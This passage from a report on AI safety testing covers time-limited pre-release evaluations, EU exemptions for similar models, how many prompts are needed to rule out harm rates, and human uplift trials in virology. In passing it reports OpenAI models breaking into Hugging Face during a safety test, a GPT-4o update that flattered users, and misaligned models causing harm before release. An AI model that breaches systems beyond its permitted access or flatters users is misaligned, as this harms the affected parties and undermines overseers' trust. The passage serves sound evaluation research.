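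Testing an earlier checkpoint can substitute for testing the final model if the later training changes nothing important. OpenAI could support its claim that this holds by running the same tests on both versions of several models and publishing the differences. The April 2025 GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, shows that a few changes in training can alter a model's behavior in ways its developer doesn't expect.

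Evaluators were making similar complaints more than a year later. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks to test models. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with capped usage, so they couldn't run large evaluations before release.

Harder tests also cost more. One evaluation company was asked to build a cybersecurity test around serious unpublished software flaws, and its chief executive told Axios that each one can cost $50,000 to $100,000. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) used simulations based on METR's data on long tasks and found that limited budgets can substantially delay the detection of new risks. This is probably the best argument for exemptions like the EU's, because they let evaluators spend their time on new models instead of nearly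 identical ones.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the short tests and limited access on companies letting evaluators in voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he said. The EU code's ordinary rules address some of this by requiring developers to give outside evaluators adequate time, access and resources. But a developer may skip these duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model, so a mistaken exemption would leave the evaluators no better off than before.

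Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued that testing just before release is too late because a capable misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. A week earlier, people had learned that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. The risk of earlier harm is a good reason to start testing sooner, but models will still need testing just before release because training can change them until then.

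### How many clean results a claim needs

A developer who relies on a light test needs to know how much a clean result shows. Kaur, whose July 2026 paper supplied some of the arithmetic earlier, calculated how many prompts an evaluation needs for different claims. The table assumes that the prompts are independent and that none of them produces a harmful answer:

| Harm rate to rule out | Prompts for less than a 5% chance of missing it | Prompts to cut the odds of this rate a hundredfold, compared with half the rate |
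|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,097 |

The middle column comes from the same formula as the rule of three. The last column is stricter because the evaluation must distinguish an unsafe model from one that is only twice as good.

Kaur compared these figures with eight widely used test sets, the largest of which has 2,100 items. Seven of the eight are large enough to rule out a 1% harm rate by the looser standard, and none is large enough to rule out 0.1%. A clean result on one of these sets is therefore good evidence that a model doesn't often do something harmful, but weak evidence about a failure that happens once in 10,000 requests. In a popular product, such a failure could still happen many times a day.

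The EU rule depends on comparing two models, which takes more data than setting an upper limit on one model's harm rate. Kaur calculates that an evaluation needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, would detect this difference only 23% of the time, so it would usually miss that a new model was twice as likely as its predecessor to give harmful answers.

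Tests of ability have a similar problem. If two models each answer about half of 200 questions correctly, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points. Comparing their answers question by question can narrow the margin, but a developer who treats any difference within it as negligible could overlook a real improvement. A larger margin of error makes the exemption easier to get, when a safety rule should make it harder.

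Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts. Kaur calculates that one failed red-teaming campaign, with the success rates used earlier (90% against unsafe models and 10% against acceptable ones), provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a passive benchmark designed to detect a harm rate of 0.1%. Nobody has measured these success rates for a real campaign, so the exact figure doesn't mean much. But the calculation suggests that an exemption from outside testing could remove more information than the developer can replace by adding prompts.

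The test prompts may also not resemble real use. Kaur compared two popular test sets with 9,089 requests from chatbot users and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the users' requests. That isn't necessarily a fault, since the test prompts are supposed to imitate attackers, and there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

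Kaur, the paper's only author, acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the harm rates are assumptions. The main difficulty with a light test is that the developer needs a rough estimate of the harm rate to choose the number of prompts, and hardly anyone has one for rare, serious harms.

### When a quick test overstates the danger

A quick test can also suggest a danger that a slower test doesn't find, and biology provides the clearest example.

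Written tests had made AI models look alarmingly helpful to people without laboratory training. In the Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, expert virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. These scores could easily suggest that a novice would get better advice from such a model than from an expert.

In a study reported in February 2026, Hong and colleagues directly tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks were harmless but together represented the main steps in making a virus from its genetic code. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

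The gap between written test results and laboratory results may exist because novices don't know what to ask, misunderstand correct answers, or lack the practice to carry out delicate steps. Even a model that answers questions better than an expert can't correct a mistake the novice doesn't mention.

This kind of error can also do harm. A developer that relied on the written scores might restrict useful answers for students and medical researchers, or spend its limited testing budget on the wrong danger.

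The trial still doesn't show that the models were safe. The percentages represent 4 of 77 people with AI help and 5 of 76 without it, so one or two people could have reversed the result. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI help runs from about a fifth as many successes to nearly three times as many. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69% succeeded with AI help and 55% without it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

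For results like these, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers decide beforehand how large an increase in harmful ability would matter, then test whether they can rule it out. It gives a fivefold increase as an example. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small trial will often find none even when the danger is real.

By that standard, the trial is fairly reassuring about these models when used by these novices. Its results are very hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase in people completing the core tasks, but they don't rule out a doubling. A trial would need more than 1,000 people to have a 95% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

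The trial also measured the effect on the average novice. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that the greater concern is usually a determined person who wants to cause harm and who might have more time, more skill or several helpers. The trial used models from mid-2025, and as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a similar trial with newer ones.

A trial like this takes months, so running one for every model would be impractical. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to estimate how benchmark scores relate to the increase in people's harmful abilities. A developer could then use a minor new version's benchmark scores to predict the increase, and run a human trial only as a spot check or when the prediction was worryingly high.

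This is the trial-level approach from the myeloma and chatbot cases, but much less data supports it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that existing studies of harmful uplift had too few participants, lacked control groups or used methods that can't be compared. A formula with a constant and four benchmark scores would fit any five studies perfectly, even if the benchmarks predicted nothing. Researchers would need to run more human trials before developers could safely skip them, and some of those trials should involve models whose benchmark scores look harmless.
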